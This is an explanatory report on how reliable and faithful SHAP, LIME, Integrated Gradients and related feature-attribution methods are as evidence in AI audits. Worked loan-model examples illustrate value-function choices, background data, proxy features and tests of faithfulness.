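# How reliable and faithful post-hoc feature attributions are as evidence in AI audits

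## Feature attributions and the audits that use them

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input to a predictive model, that divides the model's output among those inputs. If a bank's software gives a loan applicant 60 risk points, an attribution might assign 35 to a missed payment and 25 to high debt. Auditors, lenders and regulators treat such lists as evidence of why a model decided as it did. The strength of that evidence depends on where the scores come from and what someone wants to conclude from them.

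A trained model is a formula whose internal numbers an algorithm has adjusted to fit past records, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Its input features are the recorded properties that go into the formula, such as income, debt or the number of missed payments. Some models are simple enough to read, such as a scorecard, which is a table of points. A gradient boosting model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, and even its developers cannot follow that sum by eye. People explain such models with post-hoc methods, which they apply after training and which play no part in how the model computes. InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable*, an opinion piece on AI in finance, makes the usual distinction between post-hoc tools and models that are interpretable by design, and lists SHAP and LIME among the most prominent tools.

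### Audits and the claims they make

An AI audit is a structured check of a model by people who did not build it. In internal validation, a separate team within the firm tests a model before launch and reviews it afterwards. In a supervisory examination, a public authority inspects a firm's models and the documents behind them. In an outside audit, an independent company checks the model under contract.

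The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has held sessions with chief risk officers on putting its model risk principles into practice. The topics included explainability, data quality and ongoing monitoring, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published observations in October 2026. It found that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. The market for outside AI assurance is growing. Incitti's *Show me the money (and the explanation)* cites UK government research that found about 524 firms selling AI assurance,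 including 84 specialists, up from 17 in 2023.

People in all of these settings use attributions to support four claims:

- The model relied on certain inputs. A validator may want to show that a credit model runs mainly on repayment history and not on some quirk of how the bank collected its data.
- The model did not rely on a prohibited input, such as race or sex. The evidence here is a score at or near zero.
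- One person got a particular decision for particular reasons. A lender that refuses credit may have a legal duty to state them.
- A particular change would have produced a different result, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with less debt.

A list of scores is more relevant to some of the four than to others. A score for debt is at least relevant to the claim that the model relied on debt. But the list does not show whether the applicant would get the loan after paying off the debt, because it does not include the model's output for that changed input.

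### A loan example

Suppose a lender's model adds 10 risk points for high debt, 20 for a missed payment, and 30 more if an applicant has both. The lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or above. These two factors give four possible kinds of applicant.

| Applicant has | Risk points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Approve |
| High debt only | 10 | Approve |
| Missed payment only | 20 | Approve |
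| Both | 60 | Refuse |

An applicant with both the debt and the missed payment scores 60, while a background applicant with neither scores 0. The attribution has to divide those 60 points between the two features. Ten clearly belong to debt and twenty to the missed payment, but the other thirty appear only when the two occur together, and the model's arithmetic doesn't assign them to either one.

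A Shapley value averages the points a feature adds to the score over every order in which the features can be introduced, starting from the background applicant. If debt comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 50, taking the score from 0 to 60. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 20 points and debt then adds 40. The averages are (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 for debt and (50 + 20) / 2 = 35 for the missed payment, which sum to 60. In effect, this splits the joint 30 points equally between the two features.

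With more features the same idea needs a general formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it over from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$. $S$ is a coalition, a subset of the features that counts as known while the rest count as absent. The value function $v$ assigns a model output to each coalition. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For debt in the loan example, both fractions are 1/2, so debt's share is ½(10 − 0) + ½(60 − 20) = 25.

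The attributions therefore depend entirely on $v$, and in particular on what "absent" means. In the example, an absent feature takes the background applicant's value. Real systems draw values for absent features from a set of records, called the background data, and there is more than one defensible way to do this.

Scores of 10 for debt and 50 for the missed payment would also sum to 60, so a correct total is not enough reason to average over orders. Lundberg and Lee justify the averaging with a theorem that builds on a 1985 result by Young. It shows that, among explanations made up of a starting value plus one score per feature, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the scores to add up to the model's actual output. (Completeness, a common name for nearly the same property, means that the scores sum to the output minus the average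 output on the background data.) Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its score does not fall.

The theorem has two limits that matter to an auditor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the theorem takes the value function as given and does not determine which one to use. The theorem also assumes that a sum is the right form for an explanation. A different lender whose model adds 25 points for debt and 35 for a missed payment would produce the same attribution for this applicant, although that model has no joint effect and gives an applicant with debt alone 25 points instead of 10.

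A feature's attribution is also not the amount by which the output would drop without that feature. Removing the debt lowers the applicant's score from 60 to 20, a drop of 40, but the attribution for debt is 25. Subtracting that attribution from 60 gives 35. The lender here would approve the applicant at either 35 or 20, but if it refused applicants at 30 or above, the subtraction would wrongly predict a refusal without the debt.

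### LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It makes many altered versions of the record in question, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, and the formula's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME altering a text by setting a word's count to zero, and an image by replacing a patch with the average of its neighbours. The attributions depend on the weighting. On the four loan applicants, with equal weights and no penalty for complexity, the fit gives 25 to debt and 35 to the missed payment, with a starting value of −7.5, so the formula's total for the refused applicant is 52.5 instead of 60. If nearly all the weight goes to this applicant and the two who differ in a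 single feature, the coefficients become about 40 and 50, with a starting value of about −30, even though the model is the same. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's creators had chosen these settings heuristically, and that with those choices LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, works on models whose output changes smoothly with the input, above all neural networks. The user picks a baseline input, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, adding up how sensitive the output $f$ is to each feature along the way:

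$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

These scores also sum to the difference between the two outputs. If debt $d$ and missed payments $m$ in the loan model vary between 0 and 1 and the score is $10d + 20m + 30dm$, the method gives 25 and 35, the same as the Shapley values. Changing the last term to $30d^2m$ leaves the scores of all four applicants in the table unchanged, so the Shapley values stay at 25 and 35. Integrated Gradients now gives 30 and 30, because it also depends on how the formula behaves between those four points. The output of a model made of decision trees changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the method is of little use on it.

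SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the family of methods and software that computes or estimates Shapley values for model outputs. With 20 features there are more than a million coalitions, so for most models the software estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights to the one set that yields Shapley values. For $M$ features, a coalition of size $s$ gets weight $(M-1)/\bigl(\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)\bigr)$. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model there. In the loan example, that fixes the start at 0 and the sum at 60. The regression then finds the pair of numbers closest to 10 and 20 that adds up to 60, which is again 25 and 35.

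Other members of the family use the structure of a particular type of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for tree-based ones and DeepSHAP for neural networks, but still describes the approach as very time-consuming. The linear case is the one a person can check by hand. If the model is a weighted sum and the features are independent, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

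### Local and global scores

The scores so far are all local, meaning that each concerns one output for one person. A global score describes the model's behaviour overall. A common way to compute one is to average the absolute values of the local scores over many records. If the lender sees the four kinds of applicant equally often, debt has local scores of 0, 10, 0 and 25 and the missed payment has 0, 0, 20 and 35, so their global scores are 8.75 and 13.75. That ranking is a fine summary of this population, but it doesn't explain any one applicant's score. For the applicant with debt and no missed payment, the whole score comes from debt, the lower-ranked feature. The ranking also changes with the mix of applicants, even if the model stays the same.

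People want such scores to have four properties, and an attribution can easily have some without the others. An attribution is faithful if it matches how the model uses its inputs. It is plausible if it matches what a person expects, as when a loan officer accepts "high debt" as a reason without knowing whether the model used it. It is repeatable if computing it again with the same method, model and input gives the same numbers. It is causal if it correctly describes how changing a feature would affect the output.

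Plausibility is the easiest of these to mistake for evidence. Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with user studies in which its values matched human intuition better than those of earlier methods. Auditors need to know whether the scores match the model, and agreement with intuition cannot establish that, especially when they are looking for unexpected behaviour.

### How common the methods are

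The clearest official figures come from the third joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in November 2024. It drew responses from 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the firms were using AI, and that 81% of those used some kind of explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of features, was the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Over half of firms used three or more methods. If the 64% is a share of all the firms using AI, which is the natural reading, about 57 firms used SHAP.

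These figures are self-reported, and they count firms, not models. A bank that has run SHAP once on one model counts the same as a bank that runs it on every credit decision, and the figures do not show whether anyone used the scores in an audit. Still, they fit the kinds of models the firms had. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all the AI uses they reported, compared with 10% for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and TreeSHAP was designed for tree ensembles on tabular data. Among the firms, 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete understanding.

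The two authorities published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions against a direct comparison with 2024 because the respondents and the scope of the questions both changed. Most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Generative AI makes up 56% of the reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), whereas foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases in 2024. Neither law-firm summary gives a new figure for SHAP, so the 64% is best read as a 2024 figure.

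Classical machine learning is still widely used in financial services. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, found that 75% of industry respondents had adopted it, slightly more than the 71% that had adopted generative AI. But feature scores for a credit model now cover a smaller part of what a bank has to explain. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that one of the consortium's workshop groups has taken up explainability in generative AI as a separate subject.

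The 2026 survey is also relevant to who can compute an attribution at all. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the reported systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems built in-house, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurance and on contract terms.

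## How a Shapley value treats a feature that is left out

A trained model cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in every absent feature. The value function is the rule for doing so. The loan example took the missing values from a single background applicant. Other rules produce different scores for the same model and person, so a feature has no Shapley value until someone chooses a rule.

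Most current practice follows one of three rules for features that are left out. In the formulas below, $x$ is the person's record, $x_S$ is the part of it treated as known for coalition $S$, $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, and $X$ is a random record from the background data.

The fixed-baseline rule fills every gap from one chosen record $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

The marginal rule fills the gaps from many background records in turn, whatever the known features are, and averages the outputs:

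$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional rule averages the model's output only over records that match the person on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose an applicant's income of £20,000 is known and the loan size is left out. The marginal rule fills in loan sizes from all past applicants, including people who earn £200,000. The conditional rule uses only the loan sizes of past applicants who also earn £20,000.

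### A copied feature

The smallest case in which the rules disagree has two features. The model outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The person in question has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the model outputs 1.

| Rule | $v$ with nothing known | $v$ with $x_1$ known | $v$ with $x_2$ known | $v$ with both known | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
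|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference comes from the column in which only $x_2$ is known. The marginal rule keeps $x_2$ at 1 and fills in $x_1$ with 0 half the time, so knowing $x_2$ does not change the average output. Under the conditional rule, every record with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$, so knowing $x_2$ determines the output. Each feature then adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25.

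Now let $x_1$ be whether an applicant lives in a certain district and $x_2$ whether she belongs to a protected group, with the district a perfect proxy for the group. The marginal scores correctly show that the model uses the district and not the group, but they don't show that its output matches group membership exactly. The conditional scores do signal a problem, since they give the protected trait half the credit. But they would be the same if the lender's model used only group membership, or if it averaged the two features. The marginal rule distinguishes these three models, with scores of (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25).

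The size of the conditional score is also hard to interpret. With a third copy in the list, each copy gets about 0.17 instead of 0.25, although the model and its outputs are the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula for a duplicate column and shows that two fairness audits of one model could differ because of duplicates alone. Duplicates can also change the scores of other features. Suppose debt and missed payments are rare and unrelated among the lender's applicants, so that the conditional rule gives nearly the same scores as the loan example, 25 for debt and 35 for the missed payment. If the database stores the missed payment twice and the auditor lists both columns, the paper's formula gives 30 to debt and 15 to each copy, so debt becomes the top-ranked factor only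 because of the duplicate column.

### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argued that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP "meaningless" as a justification. They mainly objected that the conditional rule credits features the model does not use. They wrote that in a fairness analysis this could lead people to believe that a model is sensitive to a trait it does not use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and the model used three of them. The conditional rule gave the other seven non-zero scores, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

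Sundararajan and Najmi also found that when features take continuous values, often no other record shares even one of the person's exact values. Once one feature is known, the only matching record is then the person's own, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference between the person's prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score, whatever the model does. The usual remedy is to count near matches as matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores changed with the cutoff.

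The marginal rule has a different weakness. It runs the model on records that could not exist. In the copied-feature example, it needs the model's output for a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, who does not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the case of a model with an engineered feature, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. Once the software fills in $x_3$ from someone else's record, that equation no longer holds. A lender's model that takes income, debt and the ratio of the two has the same problem. The model was not trained on such records, so its outputs for them are extrapolations, which then go into the explanation of a real applicant.

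In the copied example, the model that reads $x_1$ and the model that reads $x_2$ give identical outputs for everyone who could apply, and differ only on impossible records. The marginal rule gives them different attributions only because it tests them on those records. This difference is useful to an auditor who wants to know which column the formula reads, but irrelevant if she wants to know how the model treats actual applicants.

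Chen, Janizek and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original SHAP paper, took roughly this position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They called the marginal rule true to the model and the conditional rule true to the data, and they ran an experiment for each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by score, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another in that order, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test nearly guarantees this result, though, because a linear model's marginal scores are exactly the amounts by which the output falls when each feature is set to its average.

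The second experiment used real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The fitted model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit with marginal scores by switching to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities used in the conditional scores took six hours.

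Using a health survey of 25,535 people, researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional Shapley values gave it a substantial score because it correlates with the inputs the model does use. The researchers suggested that conditional values could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive trait that its developers had removed, but noted that plain correlation analysis can do the same.

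Kumar and colleagues called the choice between the conditional and marginal rules a "catch-22". The conditional rule requires a model of how all the features relate, in principle one distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, and the marginal rule requires running the audited model on impossible records. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies each output by the data density, a measure of how common such records are, so that impossible records count for little. The scores then add up to a difference in density-weighted outputs, which a lender can no longer read as a number of risk points.

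Recent work has not settled on one rule. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same copied-feature function to describe the disagreement, then mostly adopts the conditional rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also takes the conditional rule as its standard, and approximates the unknown distributions with large models pre-trained on tables. This makes the rule more practical, but an auditor who relies on it has a second model to check. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its fairness test under both rules on four prediction tasks from US census data. Using both rules seems better for an audit, because a gap between the two scores for a protected trait is a sign of correlated inputs.

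Attributions labeled "SHAP" may come from either rule. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but Kernel SHAP fills in absent features from the background data regardless of the known ones, so Kumar and colleagues class it as marginal in practice. TreeSHAP exists in both versions. The conditional version computes its averages from the number of training records that reached each leaf, so it has no information about a feature that no tree uses. In the copied-feature example, it would give $x_2$ zero, and an auditor who chose it to find proxies would miss this one.

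### The background data

Under the marginal rule, the scores depend on the background records as much as on the model. The refused applicant in the loan example has both high debt and a missed payment, and her 60 points divide differently against each of four backgrounds:

| Background | Average output | Score of debt | Score of missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with neither | 0 | 25 | 35 |
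| Applicants with high debt only | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Applicants with a missed payment only | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| All four kinds in equal numbers | 22.5 | 16.25 | 21.25 |

Every row correctly explains why this applicant scored 60 rather than the background average, but that average differs between rows. The zeros are the dangerous entries because they can hide a feature's effect. When everyone in the background data has a missed payment, hers gets a Shapley value of zero, although the model takes at least 20 points off her score for it. Similarly, if a lender uses background data containing only women to explain why a woman was refused, sex gets a value of zero however the model uses it.

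Sundararajan and Najmi saw the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. They suggested that a refused applicant would be better served by a baseline that matches her on everything she cannot change, such as age, so that only things she can act on get credit or blame. This is sensible for a letter to the applicant, but the scores are worthless as evidence that age played no part, because a baseline with her own age always gives age a score of zero. An auditor therefore needs the background records, or at least a precise description of them, along with the scores. Software often uses a random sample of these records, which adds sampling error.

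Images often have no natural baseline. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, compared several ways of blanking out pixels. They measured how much of a network's original response to combinations of pixels remained after the blanking, along with any new response it created, so lower scores are better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, black pixels scored 1.17 and average pixels 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the order reversed, with black pixels at 0.66 and average pixels at 0.80. Their learned baselines did best on both, at 0.22 and 0.12, as expected of a method built to meet this criterion. The reversal is more informative, because it shows that a baseline that works on one dataset may not work on another.

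### Irrelevant features with the higher score

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a more radical objection, beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They claim that even exact Shapley values, computed for uncorrelated features, can rank a feature that has no bearing on a prediction above one that determines it.

Their argument depends on a definition of relevance. For a model's prediction about a person, a set of her features is sufficient if fixing those features at her values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

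A model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees that output whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The relevant feature, $x_1$, therefore scores ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0, while the irrelevant feature, $x_2$, scores ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

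The marginal and conditional rules give the same scores here because the features are independent, so choosing between them does not help. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, which is still the wrong order by this standard. Under the first two rules, $x_1$ gets zero because adding it raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. If $x_1$ were the applicant's sex, an auditor would see a score of zero for the one feature that by itself determines the applicant's result. The marginal rule does guarantee zero for a feature the model never reads, but a feature the model does read can also get zero.

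Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur among yes/no functions with any number of inputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score of all. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with continuous inputs and output that has the same fault, which answers the objection that the fault affects only artificial step functions.

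The critics' diagnosis has changed over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", on the ground that some coalitions should not count. In the example, $x_2$ earns its entire score in the coalition where $x_1$ is absent. By 2024 Létoffé and his co-authors placed the fault in the value function alone, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) says the same. Their replacement ignores averages:

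$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. They prove that, in general, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Shapley's formula is unchanged, and the new scores are closely related to an index that political scientists use to measure voting power.

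This removes the problem as they define it, but the new scores measure something else. For the refused loan applicant, debt and the missed payment are both needed to guarantee a refusal, so each scores 0.5, and the 25 and 35 risk points no longer appear. That may suit a lender who has to explain a refusal, but it is less useful to a validator who wants to know how much each input moves the risk score.

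The question about impossible records also arises here, because "guarantees" can refer to every conceivable record or only to records in a sample. Létoffé et al. use both versions. For the copied feature, the first version gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0, while the second gives each 0.5, because in the actual data $x_2$ determines the output just as well as $x_1$ does. Even with a new value function, the auditor still has to choose whether the attributions should reflect the model or the data.

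The new scores are also harder to compute exactly. For some classifiers whose ordinary scores can be computed efficiently, computing the new ones is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and probably none exists. The group's tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates them. In a 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. Average overlap ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on the iris flower data. They summarise this as essentially no correlation, which fits most of the datasets but not iris or the logic puzzle mux6 (about 0.7). Low overlap shows that the two tools measure different things, and it counts against SHAP only if one already accepts their definition of relevance.

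Nobody has yet shown how often this misranking occurs in models that lenders use. In a 2024 test on six small decision trees, SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, but the trees were the critics' own counterexamples. In 2026 the critics called for reassessing the most significant conclusions that other researchers have drawn with SHAP, which goes further than this evidence supports. Still, the counterexamples show that a low score does not prove that a feature did not matter.

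### The Bank Underground test

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino argue that popular explainability tools assume independent features and become unreliable when that assumption fails, as it nearly always does in financial data. Both work in the Bank's Model Review and Development Division, but the post gives their own views, not the Bank's.

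In one simulation study, researchers generated two artificial datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with mildly correlated features (the median size of the correlations was about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true weights. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods to each. Then they checked how well each method's ranking of the top ten features matched the ranking by true weight, and repeated the process 500 times. With independent features, the rank correlation was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. Features with one of the three largest true weights sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

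These are large effects from realistic correlations, but the test does not isolate the explanation methods. Its benchmark is the set of weights that generated the data, whereas SHAP describes the fitted model. When features are correlated, a model can predict well with weights quite different from those weights, and a perfect description of that model would then fail the test. In the linear regression, for example, the marginal scores depend only on the fitted weights and each feature's own values, not on its correlation with other features. The post does not specify which value function its SHAP runs used or how close the fitted weights came to the true ones. Its result is good evidence against reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives defaults, but weaker evidence for Cickovic and Serafino's conclusion that the ranking misdescribes the model.

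The post opens with the Apple Card. In 2019 women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. According to the post, attribution methods struggle to explain such an outcome, and the example of the copied feature shows why. A standard SHAP list has no row for gender if gender is not an input to the model. An auditor with data on gender could add the row and use the conditional rule, as Chen and colleagues did with body mass index. But gender would then score above zero whenever it correlated with any input that mattered, including income, so the score alone could not show that the limits were unfair. The post uses the case as an illustration and does not analyse the card's model.

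Cickovic and Serafino consider the conditional rule too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features. They prefer to sort correlated features into groups and report one score per group, or to test directly how the output changes under structured "what if" variations. Grouping works well on the copied feature, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ together score 0.5 under both the marginal and the conditional rule. But Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated variables, defining sensible groups can become a research task in itself. Grouping also has a drawback in a proxy audit. If a group contains both the district and the protected trait, its single score doesn't show the auditor which of the two the model uses.

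## Faithfulness and the tests for it

An auditor who has settled on a value function and a set of background records knows what the scores are supposed to mean. She still has to find out whether they are faithful, that is, whether they agree with what the model does with its inputs. For this she needs a reference, a quantity that she can compute from the model without the attribution method. One candidate is the fall in the output when a single feature takes its background value and the rest of the record stays the same:

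$$\tau_i(x) = f(x) - f(x'_i,\, x_{-i})$$

Here $x'_i$ is the background value of feature $i$ and $x_{-i}$ is the person's other features. An attribution is faithful with respect to $\tau$ to the extent that its scores match $\tau$ in size, sign or order. For the refused applicant in the loan example, $\tau$ is 40 for debt and 50 for the missed payment. The Shapley values of 25 and 35 match $\tau$ in sign and order but not in size, so they cannot be used to predict her score without the debt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this limit for a whole class of methods. A claim that a method is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference and the kind of match.

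### Output function, internal computation and training data

An attribution can also be faithful to different things. In the copied-feature example, the model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data.

- The output function is the rule that turns every possible input into an output. Only $x_1$ affects it, so all the credit belongs to $x_1$.
- The internal computation is the series of steps inside the model. A program that calculates $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$ has the same output function, but it reads $x_2$ and then cancels it. SHAP's general-purpose version and LIME work only from outputs, so they give both programs the same scores.
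- The training data contain patterns that exist whatever the model does. An attribution that is faithful to them credits both features.

Claims that a model did or did not rely on an input are usually about its output function. A lender that must prove its software never reads a prohibited column needs evidence about the internal computation, and the code is better evidence of that than any attribution. The Bank Underground simulation used the data as its target, as do several of the tests below, though this is sometimes unclear.

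### Why plausibility is not evidence

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the heatmaps of several image-attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will probably accept it as the reason a network answered "bird", although the same outline would appear if the network had learned nothing.

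Experts can also reject a faithful heatmap because it looks wrong. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The network may learn to use the timestamp. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the corner, which a radiologist would reject as nonsense, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the tumour would look right. This makes experts' agreement or disagreement with a heatmap hard to interpret. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays found that all seven heatmap methods it covered did significantly worse than radiologists. That is a reason not to use the maps to find disease, but it doesn't show whether the maps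 misrepresented the networks or the networks relied on the wrong parts of the images.

### Removing the features with high scores

The most direct test replaces the highest-scored feature with a neutral value, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The tester then continues down the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change quickly.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied this test to neural networks that plan vehicle routes one step at a time. Gradient scores measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Altering the location with the highest score changed the network's next decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, came within 0.02 of the gradient scores on this measure, averaged over six versions of the network. Yet the three methods disagreed about which family of features mattered,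 so an auditor could not use the test to choose between their explanations.

Other weaknesses come from the removal itself. Zhou and colleagues point to models in which either of two inputs is enough. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a fraud flag, and the applicant has both. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test counts whichever is removed first as useless. The altered records may also be impossible, like those the marginal rule creates, and a large change in output may then only reflect extrapolation. Finally, the neutral value can match one method's own definition of "absent", which favours that method, as in the LendingClub experiment.

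Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim tried to deal with the extrapolation problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test record and then trains a new model on what is left. They repeated the training five times for each method and level of deletion. Because the new model is trained on altered records, it doesn't have to extrapolate to them at test time. If its accuracy falls sharply, the deleted inputs were informative.

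ROAR results can make attribution methods look unfaithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 and found that with DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. With four other methods, accuracy dropped earlier.

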